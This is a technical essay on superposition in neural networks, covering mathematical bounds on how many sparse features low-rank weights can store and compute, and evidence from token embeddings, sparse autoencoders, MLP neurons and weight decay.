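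The theorem requires K, the number of outputs, to be less than half the number of input dimensions. A language model has an output for each token in its vocabulary, which is often many times larger than its width. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit of 2K is 200,000 dimensions, which exceeds the width and so doesn't restrict the updates. If the updates of such a model are close to low rank, the reason would have to lie in the data. A few strong relations between inputs and outputs would dominate the gradient, and many weaker ones would follow later, as the singular value with target 1 follows the one with target 5.

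## How a few dimensions can store many features

With a linear readout, r directions can provably carry at most r features. They can carry more, sometimes far more, when the features are sparse and the network reads them through a nonlinear function.

Most results on this question concern a layer of width m, but the storage results also apply to a rank-r matrix in a wider layer. All outputs of such a matrix lie in an r-dimensional subspace. Rotating this subspace onto r coordinates preserves every inner product between feature directions, so r can replace m in the formulas.

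### Where the premise holds

A linear readout estimates d uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, as VᵀWf, where the columns of V are readout directions, which may differ from the feature directions. The error is (VᵀW − I)f, and because the features are uncorrelated, its expected squared length is the sum of the squared entries of VᵀW − I. The matrix VᵀW has rank at most r, so it maps at least d − r perpendicular directions to zero, and each of these adds exactly 1 to the sum. The total expected squared error is therefore at least d − r, as Shi and colleagues derive.

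The R² scores for reading d features out of r dimensions add up to at most r. A readout can reach this total by recovering r features perfectly and the others not at all, or by recovering every feature with an R² of r/d. For 5,000 features in 100 dimensions, the average R² is at most 0.02.

Sparsity doesn't help here. The proof uses only the variances and correlations of the features, so a feature that is active on one input in a thousand counts as much as one that is always active. (Strong correlations do change the result.)

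The plain inner-product readout can do much worse than this minimum. If 5,000 directions of length 1 are spread evenly through 100 dimensions, the readout's total squared error is d(d − r)/r = 245,000, which is 49 times the error of guessing every feature's average. Multiplying the readout by r/d = 0.02 reduces the error to the minimum of 4,900, only 2% less than the error of guessing.

### Two features in one dimension

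Shi and colleagues work through the smallest exception to the premise. Two independent features, each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. The readout is ReLU(h) for f₁ and ReLU(−h) for f₂.

| f₁, f₂ | h | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

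The readout is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each feature has a mean squared error of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it tends to 1 as the features become rarer.

The best linear readout of f₁ is h/2 plus a constant, and its R² is 1/2 for every p. A linear readout that rises when h goes from 0 to 1 must fall by the same amount when h goes from 0 to −1, so it changes when only f₂ is active, even though f₁ is still 0. The ReLU avoids this error because it is flat for negative h. The linear R² scores for the two features add up to 1, which is the rank, while the ReLU scores add up to nearly 2.

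If the features are active often enough, it is better not to share the dimension. Giving f₁ the whole dimension and guessing the average of f₂ produces a total squared error of p(1 − p). The shared code's error is 2p², which is smaller only when p is below 1/3.

### Three features in a plane

Three directions of length 1 can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with a positive value t, the inner products of h with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, so recovery is exact.

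If two features are active with value 1, the inner products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU readout then identifies the right two features but halves their values. If one is more than twice as strong as the other, the readout outputs zero for the weaker one. A better decoder could still recover both, because h lies between their directions and only one combination of those directions equals h.

The code fails when all three features are equally active, because their directions cancel and h is zero. No decoder can then distinguish this input from one with no active features.

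Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the same failure with colours, letting the three directions stand for red, green and blue. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with (1, 2/3, 2/3), because the two differ by 2/3 of each primary and equal amounts cancel. If every colour uses at most two primaries, each has its own point in the plane, but this excludes salmon and white, which use all three.

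More generally, a matrix of rank r acting on d features sends a (d − r)-dimensional space of feature combinations to zero. In the example, this space is the line of equal amounts. Two inputs land on the same point exactly when their difference lies in this space. So if no two different inputs that occur have a difference in this space, some decoder can tell all of them apart.

### Sharing out the rank

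A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it takes up. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) prove that the capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

A short argument gives the rank as the limit. Let G = WᵀW, so that Cᵢ = Gᵢᵢ² / Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ², and let P be the projection onto the r-dimensional space spanned by the rows of W. Since G = PG, the entry Gᵢᵢ is the inner product of the i-th columns of P and G. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

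Gᵢᵢ² ≤ Pᵢᵢ × Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ²,

so Cᵢ is at most Pᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries of a projection add up to its rank, which is r.

In a regular pentagon, each of the five directions has an inner product of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. For each direction, the squared inner products, including the one with itself, add up to 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5. Each feature therefore has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 2/5, and the five together use exactly two dimensions.

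Scherlis and colleagues point out that Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between a feature and its inner-product readout. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, this is the R² of that readout after the best rescaling. The capacity bound is therefore the same as the linear bound, and each feature in the pentagon has a linear R² of 2/5.

A feature's share of a dimension doesn't determine whether a decoder can recover the feature. Two features stored in one dimension each get half of it, whether their directions are 1 and −1 or both 1. The ReLU readout works well for sparse features when the directions are opposite, but when they are equal, h = f₁ + f₂, and no decoder can recover from h which of the two is active.

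The features' capacities (their shares of a dimension) add up to the full rank when the features split into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces and each group forms a tight frame (all nonzero singular values equal) in its subspace. The tied ReLU autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues often learned such arrangements. Their capacities clustered at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 2/5 and 3/8, which correspond respectively to opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (eight directions in three dimensions).

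Elhage and colleagues also note that every arrangement of d points in r dimensions corresponds to a d × d matrix WᵀW of rank at most r, and vice versa. Superposition in this model is compatible with low rank, because a low-rank WᵀW can approximate the identity well enough for the ReLU to correct many of the errors.

### How many directions fit

Interference depends on how small all the overlaps can be at once. Suppose the d directions have length 1. The eigenvalues of WᵀW add up to d, and at most r of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least d²/r. This is also the sum of all squared inner products. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − r)/r for the d(d − 1) other entries, so some pair of directions satisfies

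|⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| ≥ √((d − r) / (r(d − 1))).

This is the *Welch bound*. The three directions at 120 degrees meet it exactly, at 1/2. As d grows, the bound levels off at 1/√r, so adding features to an already crowded space hardly raises it, but lowering the rank does raise it. For 5,000 features, the largest overlap must be at least 0.028 in 1,000 dimensions and at least 0.099 in 100 dimensions.

Random directions do fairly well by this standard. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) includes a standard calculation for random vectors with entries ±1/√r, where r is the number of dimensions. It implies that r dimensions can hold d directions with all overlaps below μ whenever d is less than e^(rμ²/4). For μ = 0.3 and 1,000 dimensions, this guarantees about 5.9 billion directions. With half the dimensions, the guaranteed number falls to its square root, about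 77,000.

A theorem by Noga Alon from 2003 gives a nearly matching limit in the other direction. If a d × d matrix has ones on its diagonal and all other entries are smaller than ε in absolute value, for an ε between 1/√d and 1/2, its rank is at least of order

log d / (ε² log(1/ε)).

The d × d identity matrix has rank d, but a matrix that matches it to within a fixed error in every entry can have a rank of only order log d.

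This is compatible with the linear bound, under which the total squared error between a rank-r matrix and the identity is at least d − r, because errors that are small in each entry can still add up to a large total. If all of the roughly 25 million off-diagonal entries in a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix are 0.1, their squares add up to about 250,000. But an input with k active features involves only k columns of the matrix, so each readout receives interference from at most k of these entries.

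### How many features can be active

Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a linear readout needs to recover every feature to within ε, for every input with at most k nonzero values, all between −1 and 1. If all overlaps are below ε/k, the interference on any feature stays below ε. For a fixed ε, random directions achieve this with on the order of k² log d dimensions.

They also proved that no linear readout can do much better. Even if the readout directions differ from the feature directions, the number of dimensions must be at least of order k² log(d/k) / log k. By Alon's theorem, if there are too few dimensions, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair with an overlap above ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that the readout of some feature overlaps this strongly with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the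 same sign, so an input that activates exactly k of those features causes a readout error of more than ε.

For binary features, adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as the ReLU does not remove this requirement. In the two-feature code, the ReLU made errors rare, but the code still failed whenever both features were active, so codes like it are ruled out if a code must work for every input.

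Much of the interference cancels on typical inputs. If the overlaps are about 1/√r with random signs, k active features usually produce interference of about √(k/r), rather than the worst case of k/√r. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that with suitably spread directions and binary features, ReLU(WᵀWf + b) identifies the active features on almost all random inputs for k up to order r/log d. Their guarantees for every input hold only for k up to order √r.

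Sparse-recovery decoders can reconstruct every input when r is of order k log(d/k). Basis pursuit, for example, picks the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among all feature vectors f that satisfy Wf = h. This requires solving an optimisation problem for each input, whereas a network layer applies one fixed linear map and a simple nonlinear function.

The last column of this table gives each formula's value for a million features with 20 active at a time. The values leave out the unknown constants, so only the differences between rows mean much.

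| Readout | Inputs | Dimensions needed | d = 1,000,000, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every input | k² log(d/k)/log k to k² log d | 1,400 to 5,500 |
| ReLU with bias | Almost all random inputs | k log d | 280 |
| Sparse recovery | Every input | k log(d/k) | 220 |

In all three cases, the total number of features matters only through its logarithm. Lowering the rank therefore mainly reduces how many features can be active together. For a ReLU readout on random inputs with d = 5,000 features, lowering the rank r from 1,000 to 100 reduces r/log d from 117 to 12.

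The stable rank limits the number of features even less than the exact rank does. To show this, Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular feature directions of length 1 and add the same long vector to each. They add a second long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout direction. If the added vectors have length 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, but a linear readout still works with order k² log d dimensions. The vector shared by the features accounts for nine-tenths of the squared Frobenius norm of W, so the stable rank of W is about 1.1. Weight decay would heavily penalise such long vectors.

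### When the loss favours sharing

Training may not find a code even if one exists. Elhage and colleagues therefore mapped out when features share a dimension in their toy autoencoder. With two features and one dimension, they varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the share of inputs on which each feature is active from 100% to 1%. They trained ten models at each setting. The resulting *phase diagram* has sharp boundaries between regions where the model drops the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores both features in opposite directions.

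The boundaries come from comparing the losses of these codes. Let each feature be active with probability p, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 when active, and let the less important feature have importance I, compared with 1 for the other. Dropping the less important feature gives a loss of I times its variance, which is I(p/3 − p²/4). The shared code makes errors only when both features are active. Each output is then off by the smaller of the two values, which gives an average loss of (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing therefore has the lower loss when p is below 0.57 if the features are equally important, or below 0.16 if one is ten times as important as the other.

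Scherlis and colleagues solved a related model exactly. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features, and its neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i and κ is the kurtosis, the average of the fourth power of a feature. The left-hand sum measures how poorly the model represents individual features, and the right-hand sum measures interference. Sparse features have a high kurtosis, which makes neglecting a feature costly relative to interference.

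If a feature's kurtosis κ is 3 (the value for a Gaussian) or less, the best solution gives the most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions, and their importances span a factor of (κ − 1)/2. A feature that is active with probability p, and evenly spread around zero when active, has κ = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.01, κ is 180 and the range spans a factor of about 90.

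*Emergent phases of superposition* analyses the toy autoencoder with a large number of independent, equally important features. The main experiment varied the width of a model with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. At small widths, the features split into two groups even though they were statistically identical. The model represented one group with directions of similar, substantial length, while the other group's directions had nearly zero length. As the width increased, the model represented more features, until it represented all of them at a critical width. At every width tested, it represented more features than it had dimensions.

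The critical width grows as E log(d/E), where E is the average number of active features. For this experiment the formula gives 265, up to a constant factor. It comes from comparing how much dropping a feature and representing it each add to the loss. Dropping a feature adds about its average squared value, whatever the layer's width m. Representing it adds interference, which increases with the number of active features and falls in proportion to 1/m. Above the critical width, interference accounts for most of the loss, so the loss also falls as 1/m. When some features are active more often than others, the model drops the rarest ones first, and the critical width is larger.

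The theory also explains why features outnumber dimensions even below the critical width. Suppose a model represents m features in mutually perpendicular directions. Placing one more feature directly opposite an existing one removes a loss of order p but adds interference of order p². When features are rare and independent, the best arrangement therefore always has some features sharing a dimension.

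The toy autoencoder's output depends on W only through WᵀW, so limiting W to rank r has exactly the same effect on the best achievable loss as narrowing the layer to r dimensions. While r stays above order E log(d/E), low rank would increase interference without making the network drop any features. Below that, the network would lose some features but still store more than r of them. This conclusion relies on the theory's assumptions that interference acts as Gaussian noise and that most features are independent.

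### Storing and computing

Networks also compute new features from old ones, and this takes far more room than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute d′ logical ANDs. Each output feature is active when two particular input features are both active, and the inputs and outputs are in superposition.

Their limit comes from counting bits. Suppose a network has a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and stores each weight with a fixed number of bits, so that all its weights together hold order m² bits. Specifying an ordered list of d′ pairs takes order d′ log d′ bits. Different lists are different functions and need different weights, so d′ log d′ can be at most of order m². The network can therefore compute at most order

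m² / log m

features. For m = 1,000 this is on the order of 100,000, compared with the billions of directions that 1,000 dimensions can hold. Adler and Shavit proved that the limit still applies if the network gets a fixed share of the relevant inputs wrong, as long as the share is below half.

They also constructed networks that come close to the limit, with order √d′ log d′ neurons. In the simplest case, each AND is assigned a random set of neurons, and each of its two inputs adds 1 to every neuron in the set. A bias of −1 followed by a ReLU leaves a positive value only if both inputs are active. Averaging over the set and cutting off small values removes the interference from other ANDs. This construction handles two active inputs at a time. Extending it to k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a factor that grows exponentially with k.

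The limit applies to an architecture that can compute any list in the family, given the right weights. A single fixed function can need much less. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers the ANDs of all pairs of d stored features, where the features have random directions and k of them, chosen at random, are active. When k is small enough that log k is negligible next to log d, a width between 2k ln d and 16k ln d is enough, depending on the error criterion and how the thresholds are set. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's result because the weights don't have to specify a choice of pairs, and each AND has its own output unit, so the results are not compressed into m neurons.

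Training may not find shared computations even where they exist. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a network with 50 neurons has to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Training with squared error produced a network that computed half of the ReLUs perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network learned all 100 about equally well. Shi and colleagues report that each feature in that solution used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. Squared error is enough to produce shared storage in the toy autoencoder, but it didn't produce shared computation here.

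Low-rank weights should lower Adler and Shavit's limit on how many features a network can compute, though this is an inference from their counting argument, not a theorem. An m × m matrix of rank r is the product of an m × r matrix and an r × m matrix, so about 2mr numbers specify it instead of m². If every weight matrix has rank r and a fixed number of bits suffices for each number, the network can compute at most order mr/log m features. With m = 1,000 and r = 100, this lowers the limit to about a fifth of its original value. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar count. For exactly low-rank weights, its estimate of how many training examples a network needs grows with each layer's rank times the sum of its input and output widths.

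The inference requires exact low rank. A matrix with low stable rank can still hold information in its many small singular values, so its parameter count doesn't necessarily fall. The lower limit would also matter only for networks that compute enough features to approach it.

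## Evidence that trained networks hold more features than dimensions

A network can store more features than it has dimensions, but trained networks may not do so. If they don't, the fourth premise is false and there is no conflict to resolve. Nobody has a full list of a real network's features, so it is easiest to start with the one ready-made list in a language model, its vocabulary of tokens.

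### Token vectors

A language model ends with a matrix, the *language model head*, that has one row of m numbers for each token. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the final activation vector, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and a width of m = 768, or about 65 tokens per dimension.

Liu and colleagues compared these rows in four families of open models (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. After rescaling all rows to length 1, they averaged the squared inner products over all pairs. The average fell roughly as 1/m, although they did not fit a line because the data were too noisy.

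This rate is weak evidence about the effects of training, because random vectors follow it too, as Liu and colleagues point out in their slides. It is more useful for estimating rank, since the calculation behind the Welch bound shows that rows with an average of c/m occupy at least about m/c dimensions. Unless c is large, the head is far from low rank, and its rows overlap because there are so many of them.

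Liu and colleagues cite the nonzero length of even the shortest rows as evidence that the models represent every token. This is weak evidence, since untrained random rows also have nonzero length. Better evidence is that the models work, which requires them to tell most tokens apart. But tokens are an unusually easy case because only one comes next. If all rows have the same length, an activation vector that points along one row gives that token the highest score. This would be true even if all 50,257 rows lay in a plane, although the margins would be tiny.

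Liu and colleagues also tested how loss depends on width, m. In their toy model, a variant of the tied ReLU autoencoder, loss falls as 1/m under strong superposition for a wide range of feature frequencies. Under weak superposition, the model drops the rarer features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss then falls as 1/m^(α−1). Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so under weak superposition the loss would fall very slowly. Across the four families and four text datasets, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of 1 predicted for strong superposition.

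The fit has 18 parameters, of which 16 are constants for the combinations of family and dataset. It doesn't separate width from depth, which grow together in these models. A later fit in the slides does, and gives exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth. Besides superposition, a 1/m law can also arise if many neurons do the same job and their errors average out, though Liu and colleagues regard this as a different regime, with too many neurons instead of too few.

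These measurements support the premise for tokens, but not yet for abstract concepts. A model's designers choose how many tokens it has and give each one a row, but no one chooses how many concepts, such as sarcasm or "an error in the code", it should represent. Many concepts can also be active at once. The slides call the step from features to tokens a "naive mapping".

### Feature counts from sparse autoencoders

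To look for abstract features, researchers train a second network on the activations of the first. A *sparse autoencoder* approximates each activation vector h as

h ≈ b + z₁v₁ + … + z_F v_F,

where the v's are learned directions, b is a constant vector, and the z's are nonnegative numbers that an encoder with a ReLU computes from h. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the size of the z's, which makes most of them zero. Unlike the tied ReLU autoencoder, this one expands its input, because F is much larger than m. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary, and its entries latents or simply features.

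Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. They trained three dictionaries on the *residual stream* halfway through the model. The residual stream is the m-dimensional running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

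| Dictionary size F | Share dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

Anthropic did not publish the model's size, so outsiders cannot compute the exact ratio of features to dimensions. If the model were as wide as GPT-3, which had a width of 12,288, even the smallest dictionary would have about 84 live features per dimension.

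These numbers are at least compatible with the theory of storage. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. With k = 300 active features out of d = 1,048,576, a ReLU readout that works on typical inputs would need about k log d ≈ 4,200 dimensions, up to an unknown constant, which is a realistic width. A linear readout that has to work on every input would need on the order of k² log d dimensions, or about 1.2 million.

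Many of the features also had recognisable meanings. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well the text that activated a feature matched its description. They also changed the studied model's behaviour by increasing feature activations, but acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

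The main problem with the count is that the researcher chooses F. The number of live features grew with every increase in dictionary size and showed no sign of levelling off, so none of the three figures estimates d. The model may have more features than the largest dictionary captured, or the larger dictionaries may split features into ever finer pieces, which Shi and colleagues list as a known failure. But splitting alone would have to be severe for the model to have no more features than dimensions. If only one in twenty of the live features in the smallest dictionary were distinct, about 51,000 would remain, still four times the width of GPT-3.

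### How well random directions score

A more serious doubt is whether the directions belong to the model at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this first on artificial data with known features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents.

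When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, one of the three, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9%. With more realistic frequencies, where a few features are common and most are rare, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

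The artificial data was built with 32 features per dimension, so an autoencoder's failure to find the right features is not evidence against superposition. A good reconstruction is also not evidence that the autoencoder has found them.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on two real language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, again with 32 latents per dimension. For comparison, they trained versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed random:

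- a frozen decoder, whose directions never changed from their random starting values;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
- a frozen encoder, which fixed in advance the weights that determine what activates each latent, and left only the thresholds and the decoder to training.

These restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as the fully trained ones.

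| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, graded automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction of length 1 to be 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction that lowers the loss. Its cosine with that added direction is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore change each latent a good deal within its limit. Even so, these tests clearly can't show that a dictionary contains the model's own features. The Claude dictionaries passed similar tests, so their millions of latents are much weaker evidence than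 they first appear.

### Readable neurons

In late 2026, several studies re-examined the neurons in transformers' MLP blocks and found that most are much easier to understand than interpretability researchers had thought. An MLP block takes the residual stream as input and computes the activations of more neurons than the stream has dimensions. It then multiplies each activation by that neuron's fixed output vector and adds the results back to the stream.

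In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neuron *poles* in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls these figures preliminary and says they depend on where one draws the line between one job and two. In the older attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons, only about 1.7% met the chosen standard, but the model, tools and standard were all different.

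A neuron can seem to represent more unrelated concepts when judged by the inputs that activate it than by its effect on the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about a Gospel. In both cases it raises the probability of the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this example to argue that researchers should look at what a neuron contributes to the output. In their samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

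This is evidence against mixed neurons, but it doesn't rule out overlapping directions. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons and writes to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the output vectors of even a single layer can't all be perpendicular. The model's 32 layers have 458,752 neurons in total, or 112 per dimension. If each neuron had a single meaning that no other neuron shared, they would write far more features to the stream than it has dimensions. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it reasonable to count neurons from different layers together.

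So clean neurons make the fourth premise more plausible for the residual stream. This argument is not a proof, because many neurons may have nearly the same meaning, and superposition requires features to be recoverable as well as overlapping.

Recovery is easier when few neurons are active. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many alternative MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were polysemantic, with several important functions.

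Ordinary dense models need more of their neurons. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. The largest model has 21,504 neurons per layer and a width of 5,376, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, or nearly one per dimension. That is too many for a simple readout to recover each neuron's activation from their summed output. Later layers could still recover broader features that many neurons contribute to, but the number of such features is unknown.

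The findings are evidence against superposition within the MLP neurons, because few neurons represent unrelated features. A neuron can still represent two features, one per pole, but this is far fewer than the dozens per dimension that sparse autoencoders suggest for the residual stream.

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known mixed neurons, those of the image classifier InceptionV1. Changing the architecture, but not the model size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for cars in general instead of several for kinds of car. They did not combine unrelated concepts the way the toy autoencoder does when it runs out of dimensions. This is the most direct challenge to the premise, although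 the evidence comes from neurons in an image model, not from a residual stream.

### Features that are not single directions

All these counts assume that a feature is one direction, whose activation measures how strongly the feature is present. Some features don't fit this description. For example, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring, as Hewitt (2026) mentions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

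Suppose the directions for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.62. If exactly one day is active, with value 1, a decoder can recover it perfectly by subtracting 0.62 from each inner product, applying a ReLU and rescaling. Because the directions overlap and the decoder recovers them all, the days are seven features in superposition by the definition of Prieto and colleagues, at 3.5 per dimension. But one could equally count a single feature, the day of the week, which takes up two dimensions. That gives half a feature per dimension and no superposition.

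The same ambiguity affects dictionary sizes. A sparse autoencoder can cover a ring with seven latents, or with 365 if the ring represents the days of the year. For a continuous quantity, such as an angle or a date, a larger dictionary can always divide the curve more finely. The number of live features could then keep increasing, as it did for Claude 3 Sonnet, without the autoencoder finding any new variable.

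One way to avoid this is to add up the dimensions that each feature needs and compare the total with m. A single ring then doesn't count as superposition, but 3,000 independent rings in a width of 4,096 do, because they need 6,000 dimensions. This count is more useful for understanding the clash with low rank, because a variable takes only one value at a time, so a network can keep all its values in a plane, whereas independent variables that are active together interfere.

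Hewitt's own experiments are evidence against the assumption about strength. A single learned vector, added to a language model's activations at four different strengths, steered the model towards four different tasks. Two other vectors each steered it towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. Neither should happen if each direction carries one feature and features add up. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the results show how a network can respond to unusual activations, but not necessarily how it stores concepts when processing ordinary text. They do mean that counting directions can miss information that a nonlinear decoder reads from the position along a single direction.

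### How strong the premise is in each part of a network

Token vectors almost certainly give a language model more features than dimensions, because the model has many more tokens than dimensions and has to distinguish most of them. This would be false only if the model ignored nearly its whole vocabulary.

The residual stream likely holds more features than dimensions, but nobody has measured d. The stream has to carry token information and the output of every MLP block in far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream for a similar reason, because compression is needed much more there than among the neurons. This expectation applies to well-trained networks near full capacity, since a network with room to spare doesn't need to compress.

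It is doubtful that MLP layers hold more features than they have neurons. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes features in a one-layer language model as overlapping first in the MLP output and then more densely in the residual stream. Linsefors thinks that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components than there are MLP neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder latents, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

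A language model can store many more facts than it has neurons without superposition among the neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model can therefore store a fact as a combination of neurons that each have one meaning, and a thousand neurons have about 166 million combinations of three.

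## What weight decay does to features in superposition

Weight decay helps explain why weights become low-rank, but it also affects features directly, because storing a feature takes weights. The tied ReLU autoencoder is simple enough to show both effects at once. In this model, weight decay works against superposition by reducing the number of features stored, without favouring fewer dimensions.

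### What the penalty measures

The autoencoder depends on W only through WᵀW, whose diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature directions. This matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its singular values are its eigenvalues. They add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. This gives

‖W‖² = nuclear norm of WᵀW = ‖w₁‖² + … + ‖w_d‖²,

where the norm on the left is the Frobenius norm.

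The left-hand equality is the earlier argument for low rank, applied to the factors Wᵀ and W: weight decay on two factors penalises the nuclear norm of their product. The right-hand equality shows why the argument fails here. If every feature direction has length 1, the penalty is d, however few dimensions the directions share. Five perpendicular directions give WᵀW five eigenvalues of 1. A regular pentagon in a plane gives two eigenvalues of 2.5, and five directions along a single line give one eigenvalue of 5. The nuclear norm is 5 every time, while the rank goes from 5 to 2 to 1. (With more than two factors, the penalty is smaller at lower rank and so rewards packing, which matters for deep classifiers.)

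Lowering the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, usually lowers the rank too. In this model, however, the lengths of the feature vectors determine that sum, so the network can lower the penalty only by shortening those vectors, not by fitting them into fewer dimensions.

The tax doesn't come from tying the encoder to the decoder. With a separate readout matrix V,

½(‖V‖² + ‖W‖²) ≥ nuclear norm of VᵀW ≥ trace of VᵀW,

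and the trace is d if every readout returns its own feature at full strength.

### When a feature is too rare to keep

Whether a feature is worth the tax depends on how much error the model avoids by storing it. Take one feature with a dimension to itself, a weight w and no bias. The model returns w²f instead of f, so the error is (1 − w²)f. Let a be the feature's frequency times its mean square when active, and let the penalty be λw². The expected loss is

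a(1 − w²)² + λw².

Setting the derivative with respect to w² to zero gives w² = 1 − λ/(2a). This is positive only if a is greater than λ/2. If a is at most λ/2, the minimum is at w = 0 and the model drops the feature. (Here λ multiplies the squared size itself. If λ is instead the decay in the update rule, which multiplies weights by 1 − ηλ, the cutoff is λ/4.)

For example, suppose a feature is active on 1% of inputs, with values spread evenly between 0 and 2. Its mean square when active is 4/3, so a is about 0.0133.

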